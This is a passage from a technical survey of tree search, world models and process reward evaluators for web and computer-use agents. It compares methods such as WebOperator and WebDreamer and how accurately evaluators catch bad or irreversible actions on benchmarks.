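In the usual selection formula, the bonus for an action is *c*√(ln *N*(*s*) / *N*(*s*, *a*)), where *N*(*s*) counts the visits to page *s* and *N*(*s*, *a*) counts the times the search has chosen action *a* there. The search adds this bonus to the action's average result so far and takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the search has visited a page ten times, choosing one action seven times with an average result of 0.6 and another three times with an average of 0.4. With *c* = 1, the first action gets 0.6 + 0.57 = 1.17 and the second gets 0.4 + 0.88 = 1.28, so the search takes the second even though its average result is lower.

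A Go program can try moves on a board in memory, which takes only computing time. Web agents often have no equivalent simulation of a website. The agent in *Agent Q* (2024) executes each selected action in the browser to find out which page comes next. *Plan-MCTS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searches over short plans such as "filter results by price". In its simulation stage, a model carries out the selected plan on the site, and the reward is an estimate of overall progress, or zero if the plan failed. MCTS traditionally plays each branch to the end, but the researchers chose not to, citing the irreversible nature of web environments. This reduces the number of actions on the site, but the agent still carries out the remaining ones there.

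When the search acts on the real site, the bonus for rarely tried actions makes the agent execute actions that have a worse record than the alternatives. An action with no visits has an unlimited bonus, so if the search keeps revisiting a page, the agent eventually tries every candidate there at least once. *WebSynthesis* (2025), which uses MCTS to produce training data, avoids acting on the real site by running the search inside a learned model that predicts the page each action would lead to. The results of the search then depend on those predictions.

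The table below compares the procedures over five rounds, with three proposals per page, except for whole attempts, which have one. The beam has three branches.

| Procedure | Actions executed during the search | Proposals not executed |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-3 at each step | 5 | 10 |
| Best of three whole attempts | 15 | 0 |
| Beam search | 15, in three copies of the site | 24 |
| Best-first, executing before scoring | 15, plus replays | 0 |
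| Best-first, scoring before executing | 5, plus any replays | 10 |
| MCTS on the site | at least 5, plus any replays | up to 10 |
| MCTS in a learned model | 0 | 15 |

### One step of WebOperator

WebOperator (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, December 2025) is a best-first search that scores actions before executing them. GPT-4o proposes the actions, writes the checklist of subgoals and judges each item. WebOperator uses Web-Shepherd's scoring formula, but with a prompted general-purpose model instead of the trained PRM. If GPT-4o misunderstands the instruction, the error can therefore affect both the proposed actions and their scores.

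Suppose the agent has searched for red Toyotas and is viewing the results. One full step goes as follows, with invented scores:

1. **Propose.** GPT-4o receives three versions of the prompt and proposes one action for each. The versions differ in how much of the history they include, whether they add examples from past tasks, and how they word the goal. Sampling three times from the same prompt would often yield the same action. Here, two versions lead to a click on "Price: low to high" and one to a click on the first car.
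2. **Validate.** Simple rules reject actions that cannot work, such as a click on a disabled button. If an action opens a web address, the system first loads the address in a separate tab. After a rejection, GPT-4o gets an error message and tries again, up to five times.
3. **Score.** GPT-4o judges each action against the checklist without executing it. The two clicks on "Price: low to high" score 0.4 each, and the click on the first car scores 0.5.
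4. **Merge.** The system combines duplicates and adds up their scores, so the sorting click now has 0.8.
5. **Update the queue.** Both actions join the queue, which holds four. If it overflows, the system first drops actions on pages that it can't get back to, and eventually those with the lowest scores.
6. **Select.** Reversible actions generally go first, in order of score, while actions that look destructive wait. A proposal to stop and give an answer usually waits too, until the policy has made several such proposals. The sorting click wins.
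7. **Return to the right page.** The sorting click belongs to the current page, so the agent can stay where it is. For an action on an earlier page, the system would open the nearest page with a stable address of its own and replay the remaining steps in a separate tab, comparing each page with a stored snapshot. If a page had changed, it would drop the action and select another.
8. **Execute.** The agent clicks, and the sorted list becomes a new page in the tree.

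Merging identical actions by summing their checklist scores makes the total depend on both how good the action looks and how often the policy proposed it. Three copies of an action that scores 0.3 would beat a single action that scores 0.8. This combines the evaluator's judgement with a vote like the one in NEC's agent, and it helps only if the actions that the policy repeats tend to be right.

Scoring an action before executing it can also affect the site. Loading an address to validate it sends a real request from the user's logged-in browser, as does a replay in a separate tab. This is harmless for most pages, but some links act as soon as they are opened. If such a link unsubscribes the user from a service, validating it would unsubscribe them.

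### What the search added

With GPT-4o, WebOperator completed 54.6% of WebArena's 812 tasks. Dihan and colleagues also varied the total number of steps allowed per task:

| Steps allowed | Success |
|---|---|
| 5 | 24.4% |
| 10 | 42.7% |
| 15 | 48.4% |
| 20 | 54.6% |

Some of the increase comes from the higher step limit rather than better search. An agent limited to five steps cannot complete a task that takes eight clicks, however well it chooses its actions.

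Search does not explain the whole difference between WebOperator's result and the 19.2% that Koh and colleagues reported, also using GPT-4o. WebOperator's prompts can also include examples from a database of earlier attempts on the same test sites, and it rewrites the user's instruction to make it clearer.

The ablation, in which Dihan and colleagues added the components one after another, is more informative. It used a subset of 155 tasks, so one task is worth about 0.65 percentage points:

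| Configuration | Success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One action per step | 47.74% | 74 |
| + only feasible action types, validation | 53.55% | 83 |
| + several candidates, merging, varied prompts | 54.84% | 85 |
| + plain tree search | 51.61% | 80 |
| + handling of destructive actions, direct jumps to stable pages | 51.61% | 80 |
| + selection rules | 58.71% | 91 |
| + replay in a separate tab | 60.00% | 93 |

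The agent completed five fewer tasks with plain tree search than without it. That difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the ability to go back helped by itself. Dihan and colleagues conclude that basic backtracking is not enough for complex web tasks. With several candidates per step instead of one, the agent completed only two more tasks, while the average number of generated actions rose from 8.67 to 25.30.

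The largest gain after validation came from the selection rules, which determine when the search selects each type of action. The search completed 91 tasks with these rules and 80 without them. The evaluator was the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the search used the scores.

On live websites, where nobody can reset the server, WebOperator completed 63.57% of 129 tasks from the WebVoyager benchmark, compared with 48.84% for AgentOccam, an agent without tree search. All these figures measure task completion, not side effects.

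### Where WebArena scores stand now

WebOperator's score was high for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but other systems had already passed 60% when it appeared. In late November 2026, WebOperator ranked 13th on Steel.dev's leaderboard. WebTactix, another tree-search system, ranked first with 74.3%. That figure excludes 13 tasks marked as not applicable; counting them as failures gives 73.2%.

In May 2026, Oyamada and colleagues reported that NEC's agent, which is not on the leaderboard, scored 75.7%. On the 179 tasks that people had also attempted, it scored 80.4%, compared with 78.2% for the people. Voting and splitting tasks into parts together added only 1.3 points to the underlying agent's score of 74.4% on the full benchmark.

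The underlying model can matter more than the search. Plan-MCTS scored 39.2% with GPT-4o and, according to Steel.dev, 55.3% with the newer GPT-5-mini.

Small differences between these scores mean little, because WebArena's automatic checker was wrong on a fair number of tasks. Oyamada and colleagues therefore had three people check every automatic judgement. *WebArena Verified*, an audit of all 812 tasks, also repaired faulty checks and clarified ambiguous instructions.

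### How much depends on the evaluator

WebOperator's performance depends on how accurate the PRM is and how well it generalises, which Dihan and colleagues list as a limitation. They warn that the PRM "may not capture all edge cases". Giving an answer is one of the actions that WebOperator scores, so if a premature answer wrongly gets a high score, the agent may stop before it has finished the task.

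They did not test how much a better or worse evaluator would change their results. Koh and colleagues did so for their own search, by changing only the evaluator on the same 200 tasks:

| Evaluator | Success |
|---|---|
| None (no search) | 24.5% |
| GPT-4o, one judgement per page | 28.5% |
| LLaVA, a smaller open model, average of 20 judgements | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o, average of 5 judgements | 32.5% |
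| GPT-4o, average of 20 judgements | 37.0% |
| The benchmark's own success check | 43.5% |

With one GPT-4o judgement per page, the search gained less than a third of what it gained with the average of 20. The smaller model with 20 judgements did slightly better than GPT-4o with one, so much of the error in a single judgement was noise that averaging could remove. The success check in the last row never marks an unfinished task as finished, but it gives no credit for partial progress, so it cannot guide the search towards a goal it has not yet reached. Even with this check, the agent failed more than half of the tasks. The search went at most five levels deep and considered only actions that the policy proposed, so no evaluator could select a good action that the policy had left out.

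## Predicting what an action will do

In Koh and colleagues' search, the agent executed each action before the evaluator scored it, so the evaluator could score the resulting page. An evaluator that scores an action before execution doesn't have that page, so its score depends on a prediction of what the action will do. Many evaluators leave this prediction implicit, while others write out the predicted page and score that.

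### Direct and predictive scoring

A direct evaluator goes straight from the instruction, the history, the current observation *o* and the proposed action *a* to a score. Web-Shepherd, WebArbiter and ToolPRM all work this way. A predictive evaluator has two parts: a world model *W*, which predicts the next state, and a scoring function *V*, which rates the prediction. Leaving out the instruction and the history, the two designs are:

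direct: score = *r*(*o*, *a*)

predictive: score = *V*(*ô*), where *ô* = *W*(*o*, *a*)

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built a predictive agent called WebDreamer out of a general language model, GPT-4o. Each step goes as follows:

1. **Propose.** The policy samples several actions, and a language model removes those that are clearly irrelevant.
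2. **Predict.** For each remaining action, GPT-4o describes in a few sentences how the page would change. For a click on "Price: low to high", it might write that the cars will appear in order of price.
3. **Score.** GPT-4o rates the predicted outcome 1, 0.5 or 0, as in Koh and colleagues' search, and WebDreamer averages over several predictions and ratings.
4. **Choose.** The agent executes the action with the highest average, and the real page that results is the starting point for the next step.

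*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) describes this sequence as the common protocol for agents that operate graphical interfaces. For a robot, the prediction is a motion, which a physics simulator can compute. A later section covers an experiment in which researchers deliberately added errors to such a simulator.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Web Agents with World Models*, trained a world model to predict the effects of an agent's actions, using about 14,000 recorded steps from WebArena's sites. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so a model trained to predict whole pages mostly learns to copy. Chae and colleagues instead matched the elements of the old and new pages, listed what the action had added, deleted or changed, and had a language model turn the list into a short description, which the world model learned to predict. The agent completed 22.0% of 200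 WebArena tasks when using these predicted descriptions and 14.5% when using predictions of whole pages.

### What the prediction adds

A world model can contribute what it learned in training about how websites respond, and it makes the evaluator consider an action's result as well as its wording. It receives the same page and action as a direct evaluator, so it can't supply facts missing from the page.

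*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) has the cleanest test of whether predicting an action's outcome helps. Two versions of a 7-billion-parameter evaluator were trained on the same preference data, but only one also received a predicted next state for each candidate action. The table shows how often each version ranked the right action above four wrong ones, along with two comparisons of complete agents.

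| Test | Direct scoring | With predicted states |
|---|---|---|
| *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, right action ranked first | 55.8% | 72.7% |
| *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, success on WebArena-Lite | 21.8% | 28.5% |
| Chae and colleagues, success on 200 WebArena tasks | 18.0% | 22.0% |

On WebArena-Lite, a smaller version of WebArena, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded in only 13.9% of tasks when it proposed a single action and executed it. Scoring five proposals directly therefore accounted for a little over half of the total improvement, and prediction accounted for the rest.

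WebDreamer raised GPT-4o's success rate from 17.6% to about 23% on 233 VisualWebArena tasks, and from 26% to 37% on 100 live-website tasks. When Gu and colleagues removed the predictions and had GPT-4o rate the proposed actions directly, most of the gain on VisualWebArena's shopping tasks disappeared.

Later results are less consistent. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction*, reran WebDreamer on VisualWebArena with a different model, Qwen3-VL-Plus. WebDreamer and an agent without predictions both succeeded in 22.7% of tasks. With GLM-4.5V, WebDreamer completed 19 of 56 classified-ad tasks and the agent without predictions completed 12. When no predicted outcome is good enough, Shen and colleagues' own agent sends the reasons for the low scores back to the policy and asks for new proposals. With Qwen3-VL-Plus, it succeeded in 24.5% of tasks,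 four more tasks than WebDreamer. If it runs out of attempts, it executes the best of the proposals it rejected.

These gains are also possible without a separate world model. In the ranking test above, WebArbiter scored 74.6% without predicted states, slightly more than the evaluator that was given them. Its written reasoning can include a prediction of what an action will do.

### A button labelled "Continue"

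Suppose a user asks what a lamp costs with delivery, and the agent has typed the user's address into the shop's form. The policy proposes either clicking "Continue" or opening the shop's delivery charges page. In most shops, "Continue" leads to a page with delivery options and a total. But this user once turned on one-click ordering with a saved card, so the click would place an order.

An evaluator that receives only the page must predict from it whether clicking the button will place an order. "Step 2 of 4" above the form would suggest that more pages follow, while a line saying that the shop will charge the saved card would show that the click places the order. If the page shows neither, it looks the same whether one-click ordering is on or off, because that setting is stored on the shop's server. The evaluator can then only estimate how often such a button places an order.

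Suppose clicking "Continue" places the order on one checkout page in ten and shows the total on the rest. Seeing the total is worth 0.8, and an unwanted order is worth −5. Opening the page of delivery charges is worth 0.6, because the agent must then work out the total itself. A world model that predicts only the most likely page gives "Continue" a score of 0.8, so the agent clicks it. Averaging over both outcomes gives "Continue" a score of 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.22, which is below 0.6, so the agent opens the page of delivery charges instead.

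WebDreamer averages over several predictions, but if it makes three, all three would leave out the order 73% of the time, even if the world model had the right probabilities. Its lowest rating is also 0, so an unwanted order counts the same as a useless click. On that scale, the average for "Continue" is 0.72, and the agent clicks it even if it has estimated the risk correctly.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The GUI Is Not the State*, measured how well world models handle hidden facts of this kind. They created 800 pairs of situations in real Android apps in which the screen and next action were the same but the results differed. The result might depend on whether an earlier step had moved a file, or on what was on the clipboard. A world model got credit for a pair only if it predicted both results correctly.

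Three world models got none of the pairs right when they received only the screen and the action. Both cases in a pair have the same screen and action but different outcomes, so a model that makes the same prediction for both can't get both right. The models got 5% to 16% of the pairs right when they also received the full session history, and 70% to 89% when they were told the hidden fact. Most of the failures therefore came from missing information or from not working out the current state from the history. The rest came from poor prediction once the state was known.

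Liu and colleagues also express the distinction mathematically. Compared with the best possible prediction from the full history, a world model's extra loss is

*I*(*H*; *O*′ | *C*) + E[*D*_KL(*p*(·|*C*) ‖ *q*(·|*C*))]

where *H* is the history, *O*′ is the next screen, *C* is the input the model actually receives, *p* is the true distribution of next screens given that input, and *q* is the model's prediction. The term *I* measures the useful information that the history contains and the input lacks. More training can't reduce it, but a fuller input can. The term *D*_KL is the model's own error.

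Even the full session history may not be enough. Liu and colleagues made sure that the recorded session always contained the event that mattered, such as moving the file. But the lamp buyer may have turned on one-click ordering a year ago, which the agent's session would not show.

### Wrong predictions and wrong judgements

A predictive evaluator can approve the harmful click because of a prediction error or a judgement error. In a prediction error, the world model predicts a page of delivery options when the click will place an order. In a judgement error, the world model correctly predicts an order confirmation, but the scoring function rates it highly because it looks like a completed task. A better world model would not correct a judgement error.

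To tell prediction errors from judgement errors, researchers can execute every candidate action in its own copy of the site and give the scoring function the real next pages. Any choice that is still wrong is a judgement error. Chae and colleagues ran such a test on steps from 100 WebArena tasks, with one right action and nine wrong ones at each step. GPT-4o picked the right action 53% of the time from the current page alone and 73% of the time when it also had the real result of each action. Even perfect one-step prediction would therefore have left it wrong on 27% of steps. Some of those choices may not have been errors, since the test accepted only the action that a human annotator had taken.

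In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) also removed prediction error, by letting agents try any action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. The agents played puzzle games, navigated rooms and controlled a robot arm. Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two percentage points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Requiring the agents to simulate before acting lowered the average on every type of task. The agents misread results, or kept simulating and replanning without making progress.

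These agents had to decide what to simulate and how to interpret the results, whereas WebDreamer predicts and scores every candidate in the same way. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about WebDreamer's design, but it shows that accurate predictions are not enough to produce good choices.

### How accurate the predictions are

Chae and colleagues tested prediction separately by giving four language models a page, an action and two possible next pages, one real and one similar but wrong. The models picked the real one 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The models, all from 2024, included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

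*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* reverses the test. The world model writes a prediction of the next page. A second model sees only that prediction and two pages, and has to pick the real next page over one that a different action led to. Random guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

| World model | Predictions matched correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 49.4% |
| WebWorld-8B, trained to predict page structure | 70.2% |
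| WebDreamer's own trained model | 74.5% |
| Model trained on the matching test itself | 80.8% |

GPT-4o's predictions were useless for this purpose, yet they improved WebDreamer's results. One possible reason is that WebDreamer's scoring function also receives the current page and the action, so even a vague prediction can add useful information.

Chae and colleagues examined 50 of the world model's faulty predictions by hand. In 21, the model had made up content, such as products that the shop doesn't sell. Another 13 were wrong about how part of the page works. Twelve were true but too general to be useful, such as a statement that the user would see various order-related functions. The remaining four had other faults.

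Gu and colleagues report higher figures from their own test. With GPT-4o's predictions, the right action scored at least as high as every wrong one in 81% of situations. But the test counted ties as correct, so an evaluator that gave every action 0.5 would have scored 100%.

In *Computer-Using World Model*, Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether predictions preserve what an agent needs to choose its next action. They trained a world model on Microsoft Office and gave agents either the real next screen or a predicted description of it. GPT-4.1-mini chose the same action in both cases 56% of the time, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so 47% of the time. Part of the disagreement may come from replacing an image with text. Predicted screenshots raised the task scores of all four agents tested by 1% to 8%. Adding the predicted description to the predicted screenshot lowered the scores, in two cases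 to below the agent's score without any prediction.

The fluency of a prediction is not evidence that it is accurate. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to write a forecast before each action. When they taught forecasting only in the last stages of training, using examples in the right format, the policy wrote plausible forecasts that had little connection to what happened next. They got better results by teaching forecasting earlier in training and then rewarding forecasts whose key terms appeared in the rest of the attempt.

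### Looking more than one step ahead

A world model can also take its own predicted page as input and predict the page after that. If each prediction is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of three is right 51% of the time and a chain of ten 11%. In practice the errors are not independent, because a wrong page becomes the input to the next prediction.

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer with one, two and three predicted steps. It did best with one, although two and three still beat the agent without predictions. Beyond the first step, the language model also has to predict the agent's next action, and it tended to predict a helpful one even when the predicted page offered no such option. A bad first click could therefore appear to lead to success, and the candidate actions became harder to tell apart.

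*GUI-CC* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer chains by having world models replay 500 recorded sequences of phone actions, using each predicted screen as the input for the next prediction. The best image model, GPT Image 2, scored 99.9 out of 100 for producing usable-looking screens but only 16.7 for progress through the task. Some predicted screens drifted into a different app, and others lost something the user had just saved. Adding earlier screens and actions to Claude Opus 4.7's input raised its progress score only from 13.1 to 16.4. An evaluator that checks only whether a predicted screen looks reasonable would miss most of these failures.

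One-step prediction avoids this build-up of errors but doesn't show any harm that appears later. If clicking "Continue" starts a free trial, the next page may be a welcome message, and the first charge comes a month later. Deleting a folder may produce only a shorter list of files, and the loss becomes apparent when a later step needs one of the deleted files. The scoring function has to recognise such consequences from the first predicted page.

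## How accurate the scores are, and where they fail

Researchers measure an evaluator's accuracy by having it score candidate actions at recorded steps where the right action is known, then comparing its choices with the labels. These tests need little compute because no agent has to run, and the policy and the search don't affect the result. However, the result depends heavily on which steps are used. Web-Shepherd picked the right action on 96% of one set of WebArena steps and 44% of another, while guessing would have scored 20% on both.

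### One right action among five

Kim and colleagues published Web-Shepherd together with a test called WebRewardBench, which has 69 steps from WebArena and 707 from Mind2Web, a collection of human demonstrations on real websites. At each step, the evaluator scores the action a person took and four that language models proposed. Web-Shepherd also received a reference checklist for each task.

The simplest measure is step accuracy, the share of steps at which the person's action gets the highest score. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) also gives partial credit for near misses:

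MRR = (1/*n*) × Σ 1/rank

Here *n* is the number of steps, and the rank is the position of the person's action when the evaluator sorts all five actions by score. First place counts as 1, second place as 1/2 and last place as 1/5, so a random order averages about 0.457. Trajectory accuracy, the strictest measure, is the share of tasks in which the person's action comes first at every step. The table gives all three measures as percentages.

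| Evaluator and test set | MRR | Step accuracy | Trajectory accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B, WebArena | 97.8 | 95.7 | 85.0 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B, Mind2Web cross-task | 88.3 | 82.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o with checklist, WebArena | 69.7 | 53.6 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4o with checklist, Mind2Web cross-task | 67.4 | 46.5 | 7.5 |
| Random order | 45.7 | 20.0 | close to 0 |

The WebArena figures come from only 69 steps and 20 tasks, of which Web-Shepherd got 66 steps and 17 tasks right. Its MRR of 97.8 means that it ranked the person's action second at each of the three steps it got wrong. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval for trajectory accuracy runs from about 64% to 95%.

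The cross-task set has 142 steps from 40 tasks, an average of fewer than four steps per task. Web-Shepherd made at least one mistake in 17 of those tasks. If it made independent mistakes at the same rate in a ten-step task, it would get every step right only 14% of the time. A ranking mistake doesn't always make the task fail, though, because an agent can often recover from a poor choice.

GPT-4o ranked the person's action first at every step in only 3 of the 20 WebArena tasks. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, without a checklist, picked the person's action at 5.8% of the WebArena steps, below the 20% expected from guessing. Ties may explain this, because the model rated each action from 1 to 5 and the test may have counted a step as wrong when several actions shared the top rating.

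### From familiar websites to unfamiliar ones

Web-Shepherd scored higher on WebArena than on Mind2Web, even though its training data came from websites in Mind2Web's pool and WebArena's sites were new to it. A larger test, WebPRMBench, gave the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues, who developed WebArbiter, built it from 1,150 steps, each again with one right action and four wrong ones. Besides Mind2Web and WebArena, it covers AssistantBench, which has open-ended tasks on real websites, and WorkArena, which has office tasks such as updating schedules on an IT management platform.

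For each environment in *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents*, the table shows how often each evaluator ranked the right action above all four wrong ones.

| Evaluator | Mind2Web (707 steps) | WebArena (201) | AssistantBench (30) | WorkArena (212) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 73.7% | 43.9% | 30.0% | 25.5% |
| WebArbiter 7B | 89.5% | 68.7% | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| GPT-5, prompted | 62.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% | 64.6% |
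| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 39.2% | 42.8% | 53.3% | 35.8% |

Web-Shepherd did little better than guessing on WorkArena. On both WorkArena and AssistantBench, it did worse than Qwen2.5-7B, a general model of similar size with no training as an evaluator.

The gap between Web-Shepherd's two WebArena results, 95.7% and 43.9%, may be partly due to the small size of the first test, the WebArena part of WebRewardBench. Web-Shepherd may also have learned to recognise the typical mistakes of certain models. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen models proposed the wrong actions in both its training data and WebRewardBench, and both sets went through the same filtering rules. The reference checklists can't explain much of the gap, because Web-Shepherd still picked the right action at 94.2% of WebRewardBench's WebArena steps when it wrote its own checklists.

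WebArbiter was trained on the same preference data as Web-Shepherd but transferred much better, which suggests that the training method matters as well as the data. Its score still fell by about 20 points outside Mind2Web, the familiar environment. Zhang and colleagues report that it beat GPT-5 by 9.1 points on average, but about three quarters of that lead comes from Mind2Web, and GPT-5 was ahead by 3 points on WebArena. The average also gives AssistantBench's 30 steps as much weight as Mind2Web's 707. Zhang and colleagues' page reports an average of 76.7% for a newer version of WebArbiter built on Qwen3-8B.

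WebPRMBench also shows how much accuracy depends on the number of wrong actions. GPT-5 preferred the right action in 82.1% of one-to-one comparisons but ranked it above all four wrong actions at only 65.5% of steps. For the small Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 69.3% and 26.8%. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it would have ranked the right action first at only about 45% of steps, so its mistakes must cluster at difficult steps. An evaluator that does well in one-to-one comparisons can therefore still choose badly from a longer list.

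### Tool calls

ToolPRMBench contains 984 pairs of tool calls, so guessing scores 50%. Li and colleagues drew the pairs from four existing benchmarks and tested 17 models. They trained the three ToolPRM variants on part of BFCL and ToolSandbox, so only GTA and ToolTalk test those variants on unfamiliar data.

| Evaluator | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
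| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |
| Math-Shepherd | 59.3 | 33.6 | 53.0 | 57.7 | 50.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 63.5 | 66.2 | 30.1 | 37.8 | 49.4 |
| ToolPRM-Base | 38.1 | 65.1 | 47.7 | 77.7 | 57.1 |
| ToolPRM-CoT | 55.1 | 56.9 | 57.7 | 83.0 | 63.2 |
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |

Li and colleagues tested four PRMs built for mathematics or the web, and all were close to useless here, with average accuracies between 49% and 53%. Several general models, including the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, also scored below 55%.

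Li and colleagues write that on unfamiliar data the two supervised variants, ToolPRM-Base and ToolPRM-CoT, dropped by 20.4% and 13.6%, while ToolPRM-GRPO, trained by reinforcement learning, gained 21.8%. These percentages match a comparison with Qwen3-4B, the model that all three started from, which averaged 64.9% on GTA and ToolTalk before any of this training. ToolPRM-Base averaged 51.6%, ToolPRM-CoT 56.0% and ToolPRM-GRPO 79.0%. Supervised training therefore made the model worse at judging unfamiliar tools, and left ToolPRM-Base almost at chance. However, ToolPRM-GRPO scored lower than both supervised variants on ToolSandbox.

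On BFCL, 14 of the 17 models scored below 50%, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Random choices would put them near 50%, so something biased them towards the call labelled wrong. One of Li and colleagues' cases suggests why. A user asks an agent to copy files into a backup folder. The wrong call passes full file paths to the copy tool, which would work on an ordinary command line, but this tool accepts only names in the current folder, so the right call changes folder first. A model that relies on how ordinary command lines work will choose the wrong call.

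Some of the labels may also be wrong. Li and colleagues had three models, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, check the pairs before adding them to the benchmark. They asked each model whether the call marked as right was strictly better. In the test, where the models didn't see the labels, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each chose against the BFCL labels more than half the time. The wording of the check may have encouraged them to agree with the labels, or people may have overruled them in disputed cases. Li and colleagues found 96% agreement with human judgement, but in a sample of the whole benchmark, so it is weak evidence about the BFCL labels.

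### Where transfer worked

An evaluator can still help on unfamiliar tasks. Xia and colleagues trained AgentRM on a simulated shop, household tasks and science experiments, then used it to choose among five complete attempts at each task in six other kinds of task. Compared with the policy's single attempt, results improved on five of the six. In a maze game, success rose from 52% to 80%, and in BabyAI, which resembles two of the training tasks, progress rose from 52.1% to 70.6%. On PDDL, a set of text-based planning games, progress fell from 37.7% to 33.3%. AgentRM's task was easier than that of most evaluators in this section, because it scored finished attempts that included all of the environment's responses.

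Xia and colleagues also altered the wording of household tasks in five ways. Agent-FLAN, an agent trained on the original tasks, fell from 79.7% progress to 19.7% under the harshest change. When AgentRM chose among an untuned policy's attempts, progress stayed between 63.6% and 70.2%. Part of this stability probably came from the untuned policy, which had never specialised in the original wording.

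### When a poor evaluator is worse than none

Li and colleagues also used evaluators to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL. Evaluators with higher ToolPRMBench scores improved the agent's results more, while those scoring below 50% often made the agent do worse than it did without selection.

Kim and colleagues found the same on the 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, where an agent based on GPT-4o succeeded in 31.5% of tasks alone. Success fell to 26.7% when GPT-4o-mini chose among five proposed actions, even with a checklist, but rose to 39.4% when Web-Shepherd chose. The gain did not extend to the 32 tasks on the code-hosting site GitLab, where the agent completed 15 with Web-Shepherd and 18 without it, a difference small enough to be chance.

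These comparisons support accuracy tests as a rough guide to task success, though not to safety.

### Judging actions after the fact

The main step-level tests for computer use cover actions that an agent has already carried out. CUARewardBench has 346 important actions from desktop tasks, which people labeled good or bad. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (October 2026) reports the best result on it so far, 81.2% overall, compared with 77.7% for GPT-5. Its method divides a finished attempt into subgoals and judges each action in light of the later actions in the same subgoal.

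An evaluator that scores proposed actions cannot see the actions that follow, and losing even part of that context lowers accuracy. When the researchers replaced the subgoals with fixed windows of five screenshots, accuracy fell to 73.4%, even though the model could still see some of what followed. The 81.2% figure therefore probably overstates how well the same model would judge actions before execution.

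*OS-Oracle* (2025) presents OS-Critic Bench, a test closer to run-time use. The evaluator has to approve or reject each of 738 proposed actions, most of them on phones, based on the instruction, the history and the current screenshot. Half of the actions are bad, a much higher share than a competent agent would propose.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduced CUAStepBench to test every step of an attempt instead of a selection of steps. It covers 278 tasks in 177 applications, and about 500 of its roughly 5,000 steps are errors. The researchers chose to keep tasks whose outcomes their own system had trouble judging, so scores should be lower than on ordinary tasks.

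The usual measure for CUAStepBench is F1 on the error steps, which combines recall, the share of errors that the evaluator catches, with precision, the share of flagged steps that really are errors:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The October 2026 method has a recall of 57.0%, a precision of 30.9% and an F1 of 40.1%. Its paper calls this the highest F1, but the comparison leaves out a version of SeekJudge that uses larger models, for which Wan and colleagues had already reported an F1 of 45.7%. Even when given the whole attempt, the best of these systems miss around half of the errors or flag far more good steps than bad ones.

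### Why high accuracy can hide missed errors

When bad steps are rare, an evaluator can be accurate overall and still miss most of them. The table below converts published precision and recall on CUAStepBench into counts, assuming exactly 5,000 steps and 500 errors.

| Evaluator | Errors caught | Good steps flagged | F1 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
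| CUAJudge with Qwen3-VL-8B | 64 | 30 | 21.3 | 91% |
| SeekJudge with larger models | 215 | 226 | 45.7 | 90% |
| *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* | 285 | 637 | 40.1 | 83% |
| StainFlow | 444 | 3,516 | 20.0 | 29% |

CUAJudge, an earlier judging system, has the highest overall accuracy in the table but catches only one error in eight. The October 2026 method catches more than four times as many, but it is less accurate overall than an evaluator that approves everything. StainFlow catches most of the errors only because it flags about four fifths of all steps.

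Overall accuracy on a balanced test doesn't carry over to a setting where bad actions are rare. The published percentages for CUARewardBench imply a test set of 182 good actions and 164 bad ones. Qwen3.6-27B recognised 95.1% of the good actions and 36.6% of the bad ones, for an overall accuracy of 67.3%. If only one action in ten were bad, the same model would be 89% accurate but would still approve nearly two thirds of the bad actions.

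With a different prompt, the same model recognised 69.8% of the good actions and 72.0% of the bad ones. If one action in ten were bad, its overall accuracy would be only 70%, even though it would catch about twice as many bad actions as with the first prompt. A developer who compared the two prompts by overall accuracy would choose the one that lets more bad actions through. GPT-5 showed the same trade-off. One prompt caught 61.6% of bad actions and the other caught 86.0%, but the second also rejected many more good ones.

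The share of warnings that are false also rises as bad actions become rarer. On CUARewardBench, 85% of the actions that the October 2026 method flags as bad are bad. If one action in a hundred were bad and the method's error rates stayed the same, that figure would fall to 6%, and a person who had to review the warnings might soon stop paying attention.

For irreversible actions, the most important measure is how many bad ones the evaluator catches. Readers can infer almost nothing about this from overall accuracy unless they also know the share of bad actions and the false-positive and false-negative rates.

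### Three kinds of mistake

Kim and colleagues found that Web-Shepherd's most frequent errors came from poor reasoning about what an action will do, misreading of the current state, and faulty checklists.

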